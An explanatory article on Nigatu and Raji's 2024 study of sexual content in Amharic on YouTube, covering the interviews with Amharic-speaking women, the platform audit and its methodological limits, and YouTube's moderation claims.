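# Nigatu and Raji's study of harmful content in Amharic on YouTube

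## The study, Amharic on YouTube, and the two positions

*I Searched for a Religious Song in Amharic and Got Sexual Content Instead* (2024) is a study of YouTube by Hellina Hailu Nigatu and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. It is about sexual content in Amharic, Ethiopia's most spoken language, that breaks YouTube's rules and that people come across while looking for something else. The title is a remark by one of the women they interviewed, who had been about to say her morning prayers.

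Nigatu and Raji studied what users experience when they encounter harmful content in a language like Amharic and how they cope, as well as the characteristics of the content itself. To learn about users' experiences, they interviewed 15 Amharic-speaking women. To study the content, they audited the platform, which means testing it from outside by running searches or opening videos and recording the results. Between December 2022 and April 2023, they collected search results, recommendations, channel details and viewers' comments. They used both methods because an audit can record what YouTube displays but gives little idea of how viewers interpret it, while an interview depends on memory.

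An early version of the study, *Auditing YouTube Content Moderation in Low Resource Language Settings* (Nigatu and Raji, 2023), appeared at the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms as a "non-archival" paper, which the workshop accepts but does not publish in its proceedings. It reported early findings of a "failure of current content moderation schemes", meaning schemes for finding posts that break a platform's rules and removing or restricting them. The full paper followed in June 2024 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, held that year in Rio de Janeiro. Its abstract is worded more cautiously, saying that failures in language technology "may lead to" exposure to harmful content. A lightning talk with the same title was later part of the Black in AI programme at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

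Nigatu is a native Amharic speaker who studied in Addis Ababa and spent part of the research period in Ethiopia, which made it easier to reach participants and talk to them. Because Raji could not read Amharic, Nigatu conducted the interviews, translated them and labelled the videos herself, so the judgement that a given video broke the rules depends heavily on her reading of it. Raji specialises in auditing algorithms and is a senior fellow at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The paper cites Mozilla's 2021 investigation of YouTube in support and discloses the fellowship in its acknowledgements.

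### Amharic online

Amharic is a Semitic language, related to Arabic and Hebrew, and the working language of Ethiopia's federal government. *The Effect of Normalization for Bi-directional Amharic-English Neural Machine Translation* (2022) gives a figure of 57 million speakers, 32 million of them native, while Nigatu and Raji put the number of native speakers at more than 25 million. Ethiopia has over 80 languages, so findings about Amharic may not apply to the rest of the country. Many Amharic speakers also live abroad, including in the Gulf states, Britain and the United States.

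Amharic speakers normally write in the Ge'ez script, in which each character stands for a consonant together with a vowel. There are 34 core characters with seven forms each, and numerals, punctuation and some extra characters bring the total above 310. Several core characters now share a sound, so a word can have more than one correct spelling. Online, many people type Amharic in Latin letters instead, with no agreed spelling. The word for "drum" might appear as *käbäro* or *kebero*. A search engine that does not treat these as the same word will miss relevant videos, and a filter that looks for banned words can miss variant spellings in the same way.

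Researchers call a language low-resourced when it has little digital data and few working language tools, however many people speak it. Nigatu, Tonja, Rosman and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, analysed 150 research papers to see what people mean by the term. Data was the most common criterion, but they found four aspects: social and political conditions such as a lack of funding; people and access to devices; the things people build, including datasets, language descriptions and software; and how much say a community has over the technology made for it. One paper they quote gives Amharic as an example and cites a shortage of well-annotated datasets, computing resources and expert researchers. Amharic's script is a further obstacle because, according to *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026), it has only a limited presence in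 the multilingual text collections that developers use to build language tools.

Nigatu and Raji write "low-resourced" where most of the field writes "low-resource". They want the word to suggest that the lack comes from choices about which languages to build for, not from the language itself. This wording is part of their argument. If Amharic tools are poor because companies chose not to invest in them, then the poor tools explain weak moderation but hardly excuse it.

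For much of the study period, people in Ethiopia could not open YouTube normally. Ethiopia blocked several social media platforms on 9 February 2023, amid tensions over a church split and calls for anti-government protests, and network measurements cited in the Internet Society's *Service blocking* show YouTube blocked from the following day. Xynou, in *Ethiopia blocked social media amid church split tensions*, found that connections to the platforms kept timing out in the same way until mid-July, and that Google's figures showed a large drop in YouTube traffic from the country. People could still reach YouTube through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another place, and the participants in Ethiopia had to use one. The block overlaps with roughly half of the audit and makes it harder to establish what YouTube showed "in Ethiopia" during those months, because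 a VPN can make a viewer in Addis Ababa appear to be somewhere else.

### How YouTube moderates

YouTube's Community Guidelines ban pornography, harassment, hate speech and incitement to violence, among other things. They apply to videos, comments, links and thumbnails (the still images that advertise videos). YouTube makes exceptions for material with an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context.

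In its published answers to questions about enforcement, YouTube explains that software scans each video or comment for possible violations when someone tries to publish it, and uses digital fingerprints to catch copies of videos that YouTube has already removed. The software deletes spam and known re-uploads automatically. It sends most of the other content it flags to human reviewers, who also check videos that viewers have reported. Software finds most of the flagged content. Nigatu and Raji calculate that the company itself detected 91.3% of it, based on a report covering two weeks of 2023 that Google published under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

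A reviewer can then remove the video, restrict it or leave it alone. An age restriction hides it from anyone who is under 18 or not signed in. YouTube may leave a borderline video up behind a warning, but turn off comments and keep it out of suggested videos. If the title or thumbnail misleads viewers, YouTube may make the video private. A channel gets a warning for its first violation and strikes for later ones. YouTube closes a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days.

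Language can matter at both stages. Software may recognise a pornographic image whatever language surrounds it. But if a video has an explicit Amharic title next to an ordinary photograph of a woman, or a sexual story read aloud over unrelated pictures, the software has to process Amharic or a viewer has to report the video. The reviewer then has to understand the Amharic. YouTube says its reviewers are fluent in multiple languages and sometimes use translation tools.

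### Why sexual content

Participants also reported hate speech and misinformation, but Nigatu and Raji chose to study sexual content, partly because YouTube acts against it so often. In the same two-week report, Google listed 6,320 actions on YouTube concerning nudity and sexual material, well above the figures for many other categories. Sexual content is a fairly generous test of YouTube's enforcement because the ban on pornography is old, YouTube puts a good deal of work into it, and pornography is usually easier to identify than a false political claim. Weak enforcement in this area would therefore be hard to blame on a vague or neglected rule.

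Nigatu and Raji do not treat sexual content as harmful in itself, but they say it can do harm when someone releases intimate images without the consent of the person shown, or when it reaches children or people who did not want to see it. They also warn against moderation that punishes marginalised groups too heavily. They looked for policy-violating sexual content, meaning material they judged to break YouTube's Community Guidelines. Such material need not be illegal, and it need not show nudity, since the guidelines also cover sexually explicit narration, vulgar titles and sex scenes cut out of ordinary films. By using YouTube's rules as their measure, they avoid having to defend their own standard of decency.

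The study focuses mostly on videos that both break YouTube's guidelines and reach people who did not ask for them. These conditions are separate, since a viewer may want a video that breaks the guidelines, and a permitted video, such as a frank medical lecture, may upset someone who stumbled on it. The audit can show that a video turned up in reply to a benign query, meaning a search with no sexual intent, such as "doctor" or the name of a children's programme. Nigatu and Raji judged for themselves whether the video broke the rules, without YouTube's confirmation.

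### What YouTube and the authors each maintain

YouTube's position, given on the *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* page of Google's transparency report, is that its guidelines are "enforced consistently across the globe, regardless of where the content is uploaded". The statement accompanies a chart of removed videos by country of upload. YouTube's published answers are worded a little more carefully. They describe the guidelines as "designed to be enforced at a global level" and add that the uploader's IP address plays no part in removal decisions. Neither page discusses Amharic or responds to the study.

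Taken literally, this is a claim about places. YouTube could treat an Amharic video the same whether it was uploaded in London or Addis Ababa, and still catch fewer violations in Amharic than in English. Nigatu and Raji read the claim more broadly, as a promise that users everywhere get the same protection. They have some grounds for this, since they also quote Google's statement in its European report that the guidelines help maintain a positive experience for everyone "no matter where they are in the world".

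Nigatu and Raji argue that the rules exist but YouTube does not properly enforce them in Amharic, and that language technology which works badly for low-resourced languages adds to the harm. They accept that YouTube is valuable to its Amharic-speaking users. They also allow for other causes, writing that uploaders may be exploiting poor moderation tools or that "a set of other related factors" may be involved.

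The two sides first disagree over whether people come across this material without looking for it. YouTube estimates that violating videos receive only a tiny share of all views, but does not say how that share differs between languages. Nigatu and Raji respond with ordinary searches that returned sexual videos. They build on the work of Safiya Noble, a scholar of information studies whose 2018 book *Algorithms of Oppression* described how a Google search for "black girls" returned pornography. They adapted some of her search terms, so "Black women" became "Habesha women", Habesha being a common name for speakers of Semitic languages in Ethiopia and Eritrea. Noble's example is a useful precedent, but it also weakens part of their case, because her searches were in English, the language with the best tools. A search engine can evidently sexualise a group of women even where language technology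 is strong.

They also disagree about whether YouTube's own systems spread the material. Google says YouTube tries to remove violating videos before many people have seen them, and reduces recommendations even of borderline ones. Nigatu and Raji argue that search and recommendations extend the reach of videos that should not be on the platform. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) had already made a similar charge. Mozilla recruited 37,380 volunteers to install a browser extension and report any video they regretted watching, and they reported 3,362 between July 2020 and May 2021. They made 13.9 reports for every 10,000 recommended videos watched, compared with 9.6 for every 10,000 videos found by searching. By June 2021, 189 of the recommended videos were no longer on YouTube, some because they had broken the guidelines.

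The hardest disagreement to settle is whether language explains the failure. In 2021, Mozilla quoted YouTube's sentence about consistent enforcement and contrasted it with a finding that Nigatu and Raji cite. Volunteers in countries where English is not the main language reported 17.5 videos per 10,000 watched, about 60% more than the 11.0 reported in English-speaking countries. Tubefilter (2021) reported YouTube's reply that it had not been able to review Mozilla's data or its definition of "regrettable". The complaint about the definition has some merit. Mozilla deliberately let volunteers decide what counted as a regret, and its research assistants judged that only about 12% of the reported videos should have been kept off YouTube or out of its recommendations. Mozilla also acknowledged that people in different cultures may report videos differently.

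The gap in Mozilla's data suggests that English speakers may get a better service than others, but it is weak evidence about languages with few tools, such as Amharic. The countries with the highest rates were Brazil, Germany and France, whose main languages are not low-resourced. To extend the explanation to Amharic, Nigatu and Raji rely on Google's figures for the languages its moderators work in and on other research, in which automated methods for detecting hate speech, analyzing sentiment and classifying text did badly in African languages, including Amharic. They call their explanation "likely", and this evidence makes it plausible, but it remains an inference because the research they cite did not test YouTube's software and they did not repeat their searches in English for comparison.

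## What fifteen Amharic-speaking women reported

Nigatu interviewed 15 women aged 18 to 30. Twelve lived in Ethiopia, two in the United States and one in the United Arab Emirates. Nigatu and Raji recruited them through social media, women's rights groups in Ethiopia and their own contacts, and selected them with a screening survey. They included only women because they expected exposure to sexual videos to affect women most. They may well be right, but they could not test this without interviewing men.

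All the participants had a degree or were studying for one, and all spoke English as well as Amharic. Four worked in computing or were studying it. The participants were probably better equipped than most Amharic speakers to deal with YouTube, since they could switch to English when an Amharic search failed. Their accounts may therefore understate the problem for people who read only Amharic. Recruiting through women's rights groups could have had the opposite effect by attracting women who already objected to how such videos treat women.

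Nigatu and Raji accept that the sample does not represent Ethiopian women in general, and they make no claim about how common these videos are. Fifteen interviews can show how something happens and what people do about it, but not how often it happens. When they attribute a complaint to eight participants, they mean that eight women mentioned it in a loosely structured conversation. The other seven may have had the same experience without bringing it up.

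### How the interviews worked

The interviews took place over Zoom, Google Meet or encrypted Telegram calls and lasted 45 to 75 minutes. Participants spoke in the mix of Amharic and English they preferred, and received a $25 gift card or 1,000 birr of phone credit for each hour. Nigatu asked prepared questions about how they used YouTube, how they thought it worked, what they had reported and which languages they used, and followed up on their answers. She and Raji tried to keep the questions open-ended so as not to lead anyone, but at least one, "What kinds of harmful content have you experienced on YouTube?", presupposed that the participant had experienced some.

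Nigatu and Raji analyzed the recordings using inductive thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages with short descriptions, called codes, and then group the codes into themes they have not fixed in advance. Nigatu produced 936 codes, such as "got content in Hindi for Amharic query". She and Raji grouped these into 26 themes and then into six broad ones: searching, beliefs about how YouTube works, uses of the platform, harmful content, reporting, and questions of policy, culture and fairness.

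Participants could refuse any question and still be paid. One woman said she had seen sexual videos but did not want to go into detail, so Nigatu asked how she had come across them and what she had done about it. The authors also showed drafts of the paper to participants who worried that readers might identify them, and left out details on request. One participant had worked as a content moderator for a large social media company, and the authors do not say which of the 15 she is.

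### Searching in Amharic

All the women used YouTube for education and entertainment. Students watched lectures and tutorials, and some participants followed news, politics or religious programmes. Several said that if YouTube disappeared they would need a different platform for each kind of video. Five thought TikTok was the closest substitute but complained that its videos were too short. It would therefore have been hard for the women to leave YouTube to avoid its harmful videos.

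Eight participants complained about searching in Amharic, which they described as "horrible", full of clickbait or cluttered with unrelated results. Three said it worked badly unless they knew the exact title and the uploader's exact spelling, and one of them found that even a missing space could spoil a search. Another woman accepted whatever spelling YouTube's auto-complete suggested, even when she would normally write the word differently. Two had more trouble searching in Latin letters than in Amharic script, while one preferred Latin letters.

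All but one of the women had searched in an Ethiopian language and got results in unrelated languages, such as Spanish, Russian, Hindi or Turkish, especially when they typed in the Ge'ez script. The script cannot be the whole explanation, because one participant had similar trouble searching in Afaan Oromo, another Ethiopian language, which uses a Latin alphabet.

Sexual videos turned up in the same searches. Participants had been looking for Amharic films, romance films, music, Ethiopian artists and literature, and one had typed "Ethiopian girls". A participant in Ethiopia with a background in psychology had searched for a religious song, and her search gave the paper its title. Her case is the clearest because her query had no plausible sexual meaning. A search engine might wrongly treat "Ethiopian girls" or "romance" as a sexual query, as Google did in Noble's English example.

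Some women also saw sexual or violent videos without searching for them. Two got sexual videos as "Up Next" recommendations after watching something ordinary, such as an Amharic talk show. Three came across sexual and violent clips in Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief videos, one of them while "mindlessly scrolling". Ten of the 15 described reaching such material through search, "Up Next" or Shorts. Based on the women's descriptions, Nigatu and Raji list all 15 as having encountered content that breaks YouTube's rules on nudity and sexual content, from sex scenes taken from films to leaked nude images.

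Seven participants had seen explicit words in Amharic. One of them felt that English was censored while in Amharic "there are no guardrails". Two participants had noticed uploaders blurring an explicit picture but leaving explicit Amharic writing next to it. This is some of the most useful interview evidence on whether language matters, because it suggests that uploaders expect YouTube to catch the picture but not the words. But they might have blurred the picture for other reasons, such as to avoid offending viewers.

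### Reporting, skipping and separate accounts

Seven women had reported sexually explicit videos to YouTube, and others had reported hate speech or violence. Two participants were notified that YouTube had removed a video they reported. Neither was among the seven, so the interviews include no clear case of YouTube removing a sexual video that a participant reported. YouTube told one woman that the video she reported was not harmful. Three got no feedback, and two of these admitted they had not checked what happened to the video, so YouTube may have removed some videos without their knowing. Two others "lost hope after repeated failed attempts".

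Later research suggests that this frustration is common. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries, not including Ethiopia, for *Content Moderation in the Global South*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation. About 67% had reported content, and users felt that platforms left them uninformed about the outcome. Tamil speakers were the most likely to say that platforms ignored their reports, while Kiswahili speakers described better results. Both languages are low-resourced, so a shortage of data does not by itself determine how well reporting works.

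*No Safe Scroll* (2025), by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), examines gendered hate speech on YouTube and TikTok in Ethiopia. At CIR's workshops in 2024 and 2025, 87% of the YouTube users had seen such hate speech on the site, but only 40% had reported it. Some participants had stopped reporting because the platforms did not act. Participants worked on human rights, gender-based violence or online safety, so they were probably more willing than most people to report a video.

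If people stop reporting, YouTube has to rely on its software alone, which matters most in a language the software handles badly. The former moderator suggested to Nigatu that Amharic content might get low priority because of "automated failures" or because users report too little. If she is right, poor enforcement can discourage the reports that would improve it.

Most of the other coping strategies involved managing recommendations. Four women used YouTube's "Do not recommend" option. Three skipped the videos, and one of them hurried past because she believed even hovering over a video would bring more like it. Another woman kept three Google accounts, for religious, educational and casual viewing, so that nothing disturbing would interrupt a sermon or lecture, but her searches were still "not ideal".

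An experiment with simulated users helps explain why such measures might only partly work. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had each simulated user watch 40 videos on one topic, then repeatedly use a single method to try to get rid of that topic. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing on average 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. No method significantly reduced the recommendations shown beside a playing video. They also cite earlier research in which viewing history did not affect search results. Their experiment, run in 2022, used political and anti-religious videos, not Amharic or sexual ones. If YouTube treats Amharic and sexual videos the same way, a participant could clear many of them from her homepage but could do little about "Up Next" or search, where many of the women had come across the videos.

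### Who decides what is harmful

Five participants asked who gets to define harm or fairness. One business owner in Ethiopia thought that people in different countries had different ideas of right and wrong, and said of the platforms, "I think they only take their own way of defining what is right." *Decolonizing Content Moderation* (Shahid and Vashistha, 2023) reports similar complaints from Facebook users in Bangladesh. Facebook had restricted all 19 interviewees for breaking its rules, which gave them a grievance of their own, but they also felt that the company judged them by Western norms.

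There is survey evidence that views of sexual content vary by country. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, asked 1,696 people in eight countries how large a fine various kinds of post deserved and how much Facebook should spend to remove them immediately. The researchers then ranked 66 kinds of content by severity. Sexually explicit language ranked 43 places higher in the country that took it most seriously than in the country that took it least seriously. The survey did not include Ethiopia, and a low rank does not mean that people wanted the content left up. Still, the results suggest that one set of priorities may not suit everybody.

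Local norms can also do harm. One of Nigatu's participants, who had a background in political science, described videos that shamed women for how they dressed and called for them to be beaten or locked up. She thought the uploaders were using Ethiopia's conservative culture to win approval, and feared the videos could lead to physical violence. CIR found similar attitudes in comments on YouTube and TikTok, where people attacked feminism as a threat to traditional values and sexualised women who challenged gender roles. A moderator who deferred to those values might leave the shaming videos up and remove the women's replies.

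Nigatu and Raji recommend that platforms explore "culturally aware and context-specific moderation strategies". They also call for caution in identifying violators and warn against punishing marginalised groups too heavily, citing research on the disproportionate removal of posts by transgender and Black users. Whether these aims are compatible depends on what "culturally aware" means, which the authors leave fairly open. It could mean employing people who understand Amharic well enough to apply the existing rules, or changing the rules to suit Ethiopian opinion.

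*Think Outside the Data* (2025), an interview study with 22 AI experts, notes that technology companies have missed ethnic hate speech in Swahili and wrongly removed Tamil news articles. Someone who knows the language can help prevent both kinds of mistake. Former moderators of content in Quechua, an Indigenous language of South America, told Elswah and colleagues that harmful posts stayed up because the abusive terms had no equivalent in the Spanish-language policy. A reviewer competent in Amharic could tell an abusive comment from one defending its target. A crude filter for sexual words might have deleted a comment that one of Nigatu and Raji's participants wrote in support of a woman whose video someone had released without her consent.

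Changing the rules is riskier. Elswah and colleagues report that YouTube applies broadly the same rules everywhere, while TikTok adapts some of its rules to each region. TikTok moderators told the researchers that they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow it if it came from Tunisia. One had instructions to measure how many centimetres of cleavage were visible. Such rules respect local opinion at the expense of women who disagree with it. Uniform rules have gaps too. Tamil users complained that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because American policies did not mention it. A platform could fill such gaps by protecting more people, without adopting local standards of modesty.

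The interviews make a much stronger case for better enforcement than for different rules. Most of what the women described, including the leaked images and the harassment, already breaks YouTube's guidelines. Enforcing those guidelines properly in Amharic would help the woman who searched for a religious song and the one who objected to the shaming videos. It would not fully address the concern of the business owner, who wanted to know why a foreign company should write the rules at all.

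Local control raises the question of who would represent the culture. Shahid and Vashistha warn that platforms often recruit local moderators from power hierarchies and government agencies, which can help governments suppress dissent. Nigatu and Raji suggest that governments could set up agencies to make platforms disclose how their policies account for local languages. These agencies could require platforms to report how many reviewers read Amharic, without having a say over individual videos. Giving them wider powers would be dangerous in a country whose authorities blocked YouTube during the study.

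## What the searches, recommendations, channels and comments showed

Nigatu and Raji used the audit to check whether harmless searches returned sexual videos, as the women had described, and to examine the videos, the channels that posted them and the viewers' responses. Several of the figures can look like estimates of how common such videos are, but the audit was not designed to measure that.

### How the audit worked

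The first search queries came from a list of Ethiopia's most common YouTube searches in 2022 and from the terms adapted from Noble. In a trial run, several popular, innocent searches returned sexual videos, including searches for the names of famous children's programmes. Nigatu and Raji then added the harmless tags on those videos as new queries, until further additions produced nothing new. The final list had 61 queries, 31 in Latin letters and 30 in Ge'ez script. The Latin queries included both English words, such as "Doctor", and Amharic words spelled in Latin letters.

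Nigatu and Raji ran 61 queries through YouTube's API, which lets a program request data without using the website. They collected the top 50 results for each query in Ethiopia, the United States, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. This could have produced up to 15,250 results, but they gathered 9,313 and do not explain the difference.

Nigatu and Raji set the location of each API search by giving coordinates, which probably did not do what they wanted. According to Google's documentation page *Search*, coordinates limit the results to videos tagged with a place inside a given area. A search centred on Addis Ababa would therefore return videos tagged as being from around there, wherever their viewers were. A shortage of tagged videos might also explain why they got fewer results than the maximum. The search data are weak evidence of what viewers in the five countries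 would have seen.

To collect recommendations, Nigatu and Raji opened each sexual video they had found by searching and used a tool called Tracking Exposed to record what YouTube suggested next. This gave them 3,336 recommended videos. They collected the American data from within the United States and used a VPN to appear to be in the other four countries. They stayed signed out, cleared the browser's data before every query and used a private window so that earlier viewing would not influence the results. The results therefore don't reflect how viewing history shapes what most people see on YouTube.

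Nigatu and Raji stayed signed out, and signed-out visitors cannot watch age-restricted videos. YouTube had therefore presumably neither removed nor age-restricted the videos they opened, so a child could have watched them.

The Ethiopian recommendations also raise a problem, because the block that Xynou documented would presumably have affected a VPN server inside the country. Nigatu and Raji do not say when they collected the data for each location. The Ethiopian figures may date from before the block, or the server may only have appeared to be in Ethiopia.

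Nigatu opened the videos and labelled each one by its title, thumbnail, sound and pictures. Searches and recommendations together produced 12,649 results, and the labelling and analysis lasted until July 2023. Some of the material was distressing, and Nigatu and Raji talked regularly about how the work was affecting Nigatu's mental health.

No second Amharic speaker labelled the videos, so nobody knows how often another person would have agreed with her. *An Amharic sexually explicit content detection model* (Endalie, 2026) gives a reason to expect some disagreement. It reports that one obscene insult can pass as casual talk in Dire Dawa, in eastern Ethiopia, but lead to violence in Gojjam or Gonder, in the north. Such regional differences would matter more for a vulgar title than for a recording of people having sex.

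### Search results

In Latin letters, 19 of the 31 queries returned between 2 and 10 sexual videos in the top 50, and "Doctor" returned the most. In Ge'ez script, 17 queries returned between 1 and 12. The name of a children's programme returned the most, followed by "Habesha Doctor". The paper gives the number of Ge'ez queries here as 31, which seems to be a slip, because one of the Latin queries, a common search with "vew" typed for "new", had no Amharic equivalent. With either total, more than half of the queries in each script returned sexual videos.

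Nigatu and Raji illustrate the problem with a search for "Doctor" in Ge'ez script. The first four results were harmless and came from a news channel, two talk shows (one with a psychiatrist), and a channel on which Ethiopian doctors discuss medicine. The fifth was a sexual video from a channel whose name began with "Dr." The video's thumbnail combined an ordinary picture of a young woman with explicit Amharic text. A search in Latin letters for a famous television show returned three episodes of the show, followed by a sexual video.

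These two examples are better evidence than the counts in one respect, because they come from screenshots of YouTube's own pages and so do not depend on how the API handles locations. They also show that viewers could see explicit words in the list of results without clicking on anything.

The screenshots also suggest why the videos appeared in search results. A channel with "Dr." in its name matches a search for "Doctor", and some uploaders put the names of popular shows and celebrities in their descriptions as hashtags. Uploaders apparently planted these words for YouTube's search engine to match. Sometimes the match was accidental. While labelling videos, Nigatu and Raji searched for the title of one and got pornographic playlists called "Good", because an Amharic expression of astonishment sounds like the English word.

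The totals of 19 and 17 combine searches known to be popular with queries taken from videos the researchers had already found. If an uploader tags a sexual video with the name of a comedy programme, and researchers who find the video then search for that name, they are quite likely to find the same video again. Even the popular searches are not weighted by how often people make them. The totals therefore don't show that more than half of ordinary Amharic searches return sexual videos.

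The basic finding holds despite the circularity, because the trial run returned sexual videos before Nigatu and Raji had added any tags. Uploaders presumably choose the names of famous shows because many people search for them, so the added queries are not entirely artificial.

Anyone repeating the searches would probably get different counts. Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, sent YouTube's API the same queries about six topics, including Brexit and the 2014 World Cup, every five days for 12 weeks. All the queries concerned past events, so the results should have stayed almost the same. By the end, only about 46% of the videos returned for some topics had also been in the first set. Deletions could not account for this, since later sets also included videos that had been missing from earlier ones.

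The smallest topic, the Higgs boson, gave much steadier results. Amharic queries may draw on similarly small pools of videos, so the problem could be milder for them. Efstratiou also sorted results by date and tested the API two years after the audit, so the experiment is only a rough guide to how stable Nigatu and Raji's counts were.

### Recommendations

After Nigatu and Raji opened a sexual video, the share of recommendations that were also sexual ranged from about 16% in Saudi Arabia to 45% in Ethiopia. Their table gives only percentages for each location, but readers can work out the likely counts because the percentages for the 11 categories of video in each column fit whole numbers of videos only for certain totals.

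| Location | Sexual share reported by Nigatu and Raji | Recommended videos (calculated) | Sexual videos (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ethiopia | 45.15% | 660 | 298 |
| United Kingdom | 38.25% | 549 | 210 |
| United Arab Emirates | 35.52% | 594 | 211 |
| United States | 18.67% | 525 | 98 |
| Saudi Arabia | 15.78% | 1,008 | 159 |
| All five | not reported | 3,336 | 976 |

The calculated totals add up to 3,336, the number Nigatu and Raji report, which suggests the totals are right. Overall, about 29% of the recommendations were sexual. Without Saudi Arabia, which supplied 30% of the videos and had the lowest share, the figure is 35%.

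Every one of these recommendations followed a video that Nigatu and Raji had already judged to break the rules. Recommendation systems tend to suggest more of what someone is watching, so to test whether YouTube leads people from harmless videos to sexual ones, they would have had to open harmless videos too and compare the results. They did not, so the study's only evidence for that route comes from two women who described it in interviews.

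The figures are more informative about what happens after a mistaken click. Someone who searches for "Doctor" and clicks on the fifth result could find that a large share of the next recommendations are sexual. In one case, all the recommendations beside a video were sexual videos from the same channel. This is hard to reconcile with YouTube's statement that it limits recommendations even of borderline videos. If YouTube's systems had detected that these videos were violations, YouTube should not have recommended them at all.

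The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Nigatu and Raji do not say how many videos they opened in each country or whether they opened the same ones. The calculated totals range from 525 to 1,008, which suggests that the collection was uneven. If the Ethiopian set happened to include more videos from channels that post only sexual material, its share would be higher for that reason alone. The table is therefore not good evidence that YouTube treats viewers in Ethiopia worse than viewers in Saudi Arabia.

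The "sexual" label was also broad, covering narrated sexual stories, recordings of sex and phone sex, leaked videos, sex scenes from films, videos advocating rape and videos of animals mating. The film scenes belong in the count because YouTube's *Nudity & Sexual Content Policy* bans such clips. Videos of animals mating in a zoo are more doubtful, as are educational videos with explicit thumbnails, which Nigatu and Raji included because the thumbnail may break the rules when the video does not. The table does not break the category down, so it is impossible to say how much of the 29% YouTube would have removed if it had reviewed every video.

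Nigatu and Raji found a sexual video involving a minor, and a spoken account, accompanied by explicit images, of a sexual assault on public transport. Another video, which a migrant worker had recorded with a hidden camera, showed her employer sexually abusing her. She may have made the recording as evidence, and YouTube's rules allow some exceptions for documentary material. A reviewer would need to know who had posted the video, why, and whether she had agreed to this.

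### The channels

The sexual videos came from 131 channels, 30 found through search and 110 through recommendations, so nine must have appeared in both. The abstract gives the total as 120, and Nigatu and Raji do not explain the discrepancy.

Of the 30 channels found through search, 25 posted only Ethiopian content in Amharic, but only 53 of the 110 found through recommendations posted Ethiopian content in Amharic. The largest channel had 36 million subscribers, more than Nigatu and Raji's figure for native Amharic speakers, and one had 28 billion views. These numbers suggest that the broad label brought in some big international channels. They also mean that part of the 29% consists of videos in other languages, which makes it harder to blame the recommendations on poor moderation of Amharic.

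Of the 90 channels that listed a location, 35 listed the United States, 11 listed the United Kingdom, and none listed Ethiopia. Channel owners choose what to enter, so this is weak evidence of where they live. If the locations are accurate, much of the material reaching viewers in Ethiopia comes from abroad, and Ethiopian authorities would have little power over the people making it.

YouTube had verified 34 of the channels. According to YouTube's *Verification badges on channels*, the badge marks the official channel of a creator, company or public figure. Owners can normally apply once they have 100,000 subscribers, and YouTube then checks that the channel is authentic and complete. YouTube says the badge is not an endorsement, but in a blog post, YouTube (2019) acknowledged that nearly a third of users had mistaken it for an endorsement of a channel's content.

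Some of the 34 may be large, legitimate channels that posted the occasional film clip, but at least one posted only sexual videos in Amharic. That channel had 169,000 subscribers, over 23 million views and a name beginning with "Dr.", and gave its location as the United Kingdom. According to YouTube's page, the company reviews each channel that applies for a badge and reserves the right to remove the badge from channels that break its rules. YouTube had apparently confirmed whose channel this was but had not acted on what it posted.

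Nigatu and Raji identified posing as a medical adviser as one of the main tactics channels used. These channels used the title "Dr." and promised health or lifestyle advice, but posted narrated sex stories. One unverified channel with 52,400 subscribers added a disclaimer in English that its videos were for educational purposes only. YouTube makes an exception for educational material, so the channel may have written the disclaimer for YouTube's reviewers as much as for its viewers.

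Other channels put the explicit material where only an Amharic speaker would notice it. Some wrote explicit Amharic next to stock photographs or ordinary pictures of Ethiopian celebrities. Others played explicit Amharic audio over unrelated footage, in one case a demonstration of a website-building service. One video was described in English as a lesson about microbes, but the Amharic text was sexual. Some uploaders mixed Ge'ez and Latin letters within explicit words, which could defeat a simple word filter.

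Nigatu and Raji call all of these ways of avoiding moderation, along with popular hashtags, links to similar channels and posted phone numbers. The hashtags and links could simply be marketing. The harmless English descriptions are stronger evidence of evasion, since it is hard to see why anyone would write one for an Amharic sex story except to mislead people or software reading only the English. But Nigatu and Raji did not interview any uploaders or count how many channels used each tactic.

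### The comments

Nigatu and Raji collected 406 comments, 371 of them legible, from three of the most popular videos on one channel. They describe it as the channel with the most views. This presumably means the most viewed of the Amharic channels, because many of the comments address a "doctor". The comments give some idea of who was watching that channel, but may not be typical of other channels.

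Many commenters treated the person as a doctor. Some thanked the doctor for sharing wisdom, and one described a real medical condition and asked for advice. Even some critics accepted the claim, complaining that doctors should not behave like this. Others asked whether the person was a doctor. Nigatu and Raji found no clear evidence of any medical qualification beyond the channel's own description.

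Only 5.17% of the comments, or about 21, explicitly opposed the videos. Some objected on religious or cultural grounds or worried about children. One commenter, responding to advice about violent sex, told the uploader that it would ruin people's marriages. People who dislike a video often leave without commenting, so the low figure does not mean that most viewers approved. But the comments do show that part of the audience wanted this material. People who were single or about to marry wrote that they would try the advice later, and a married commenter said she was listening carefully for her husband's sake. For them, the harm would come from bad or dangerous advice, a different problem from a sexual video appearing in a search for a religious song.

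The comment sections were also unsafe. They included ethnic slurs, threats of sexual violence and remarks that disregarded consent. Even so, commenters shared personal details such as their age, marital status and where they lived. One said they were 16 and described how the video had affected how they thought about intimacy. Another posted a phone number, written partly in words, and offered abortion pills to women in a particular city.

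About 7% of the comments mentioned a location, and roughly half of those, about 15 comments, placed the writer in the Middle East. Some of the writers appeared to be migrant domestic workers, judging by their usernames and by phrases such workers use for themselves online. Some commenters asked others to pray that they would get home. None of the 15 interview participants gave domestic work as her occupation, so the study's evidence about this group comes almost entirely from these few comments.

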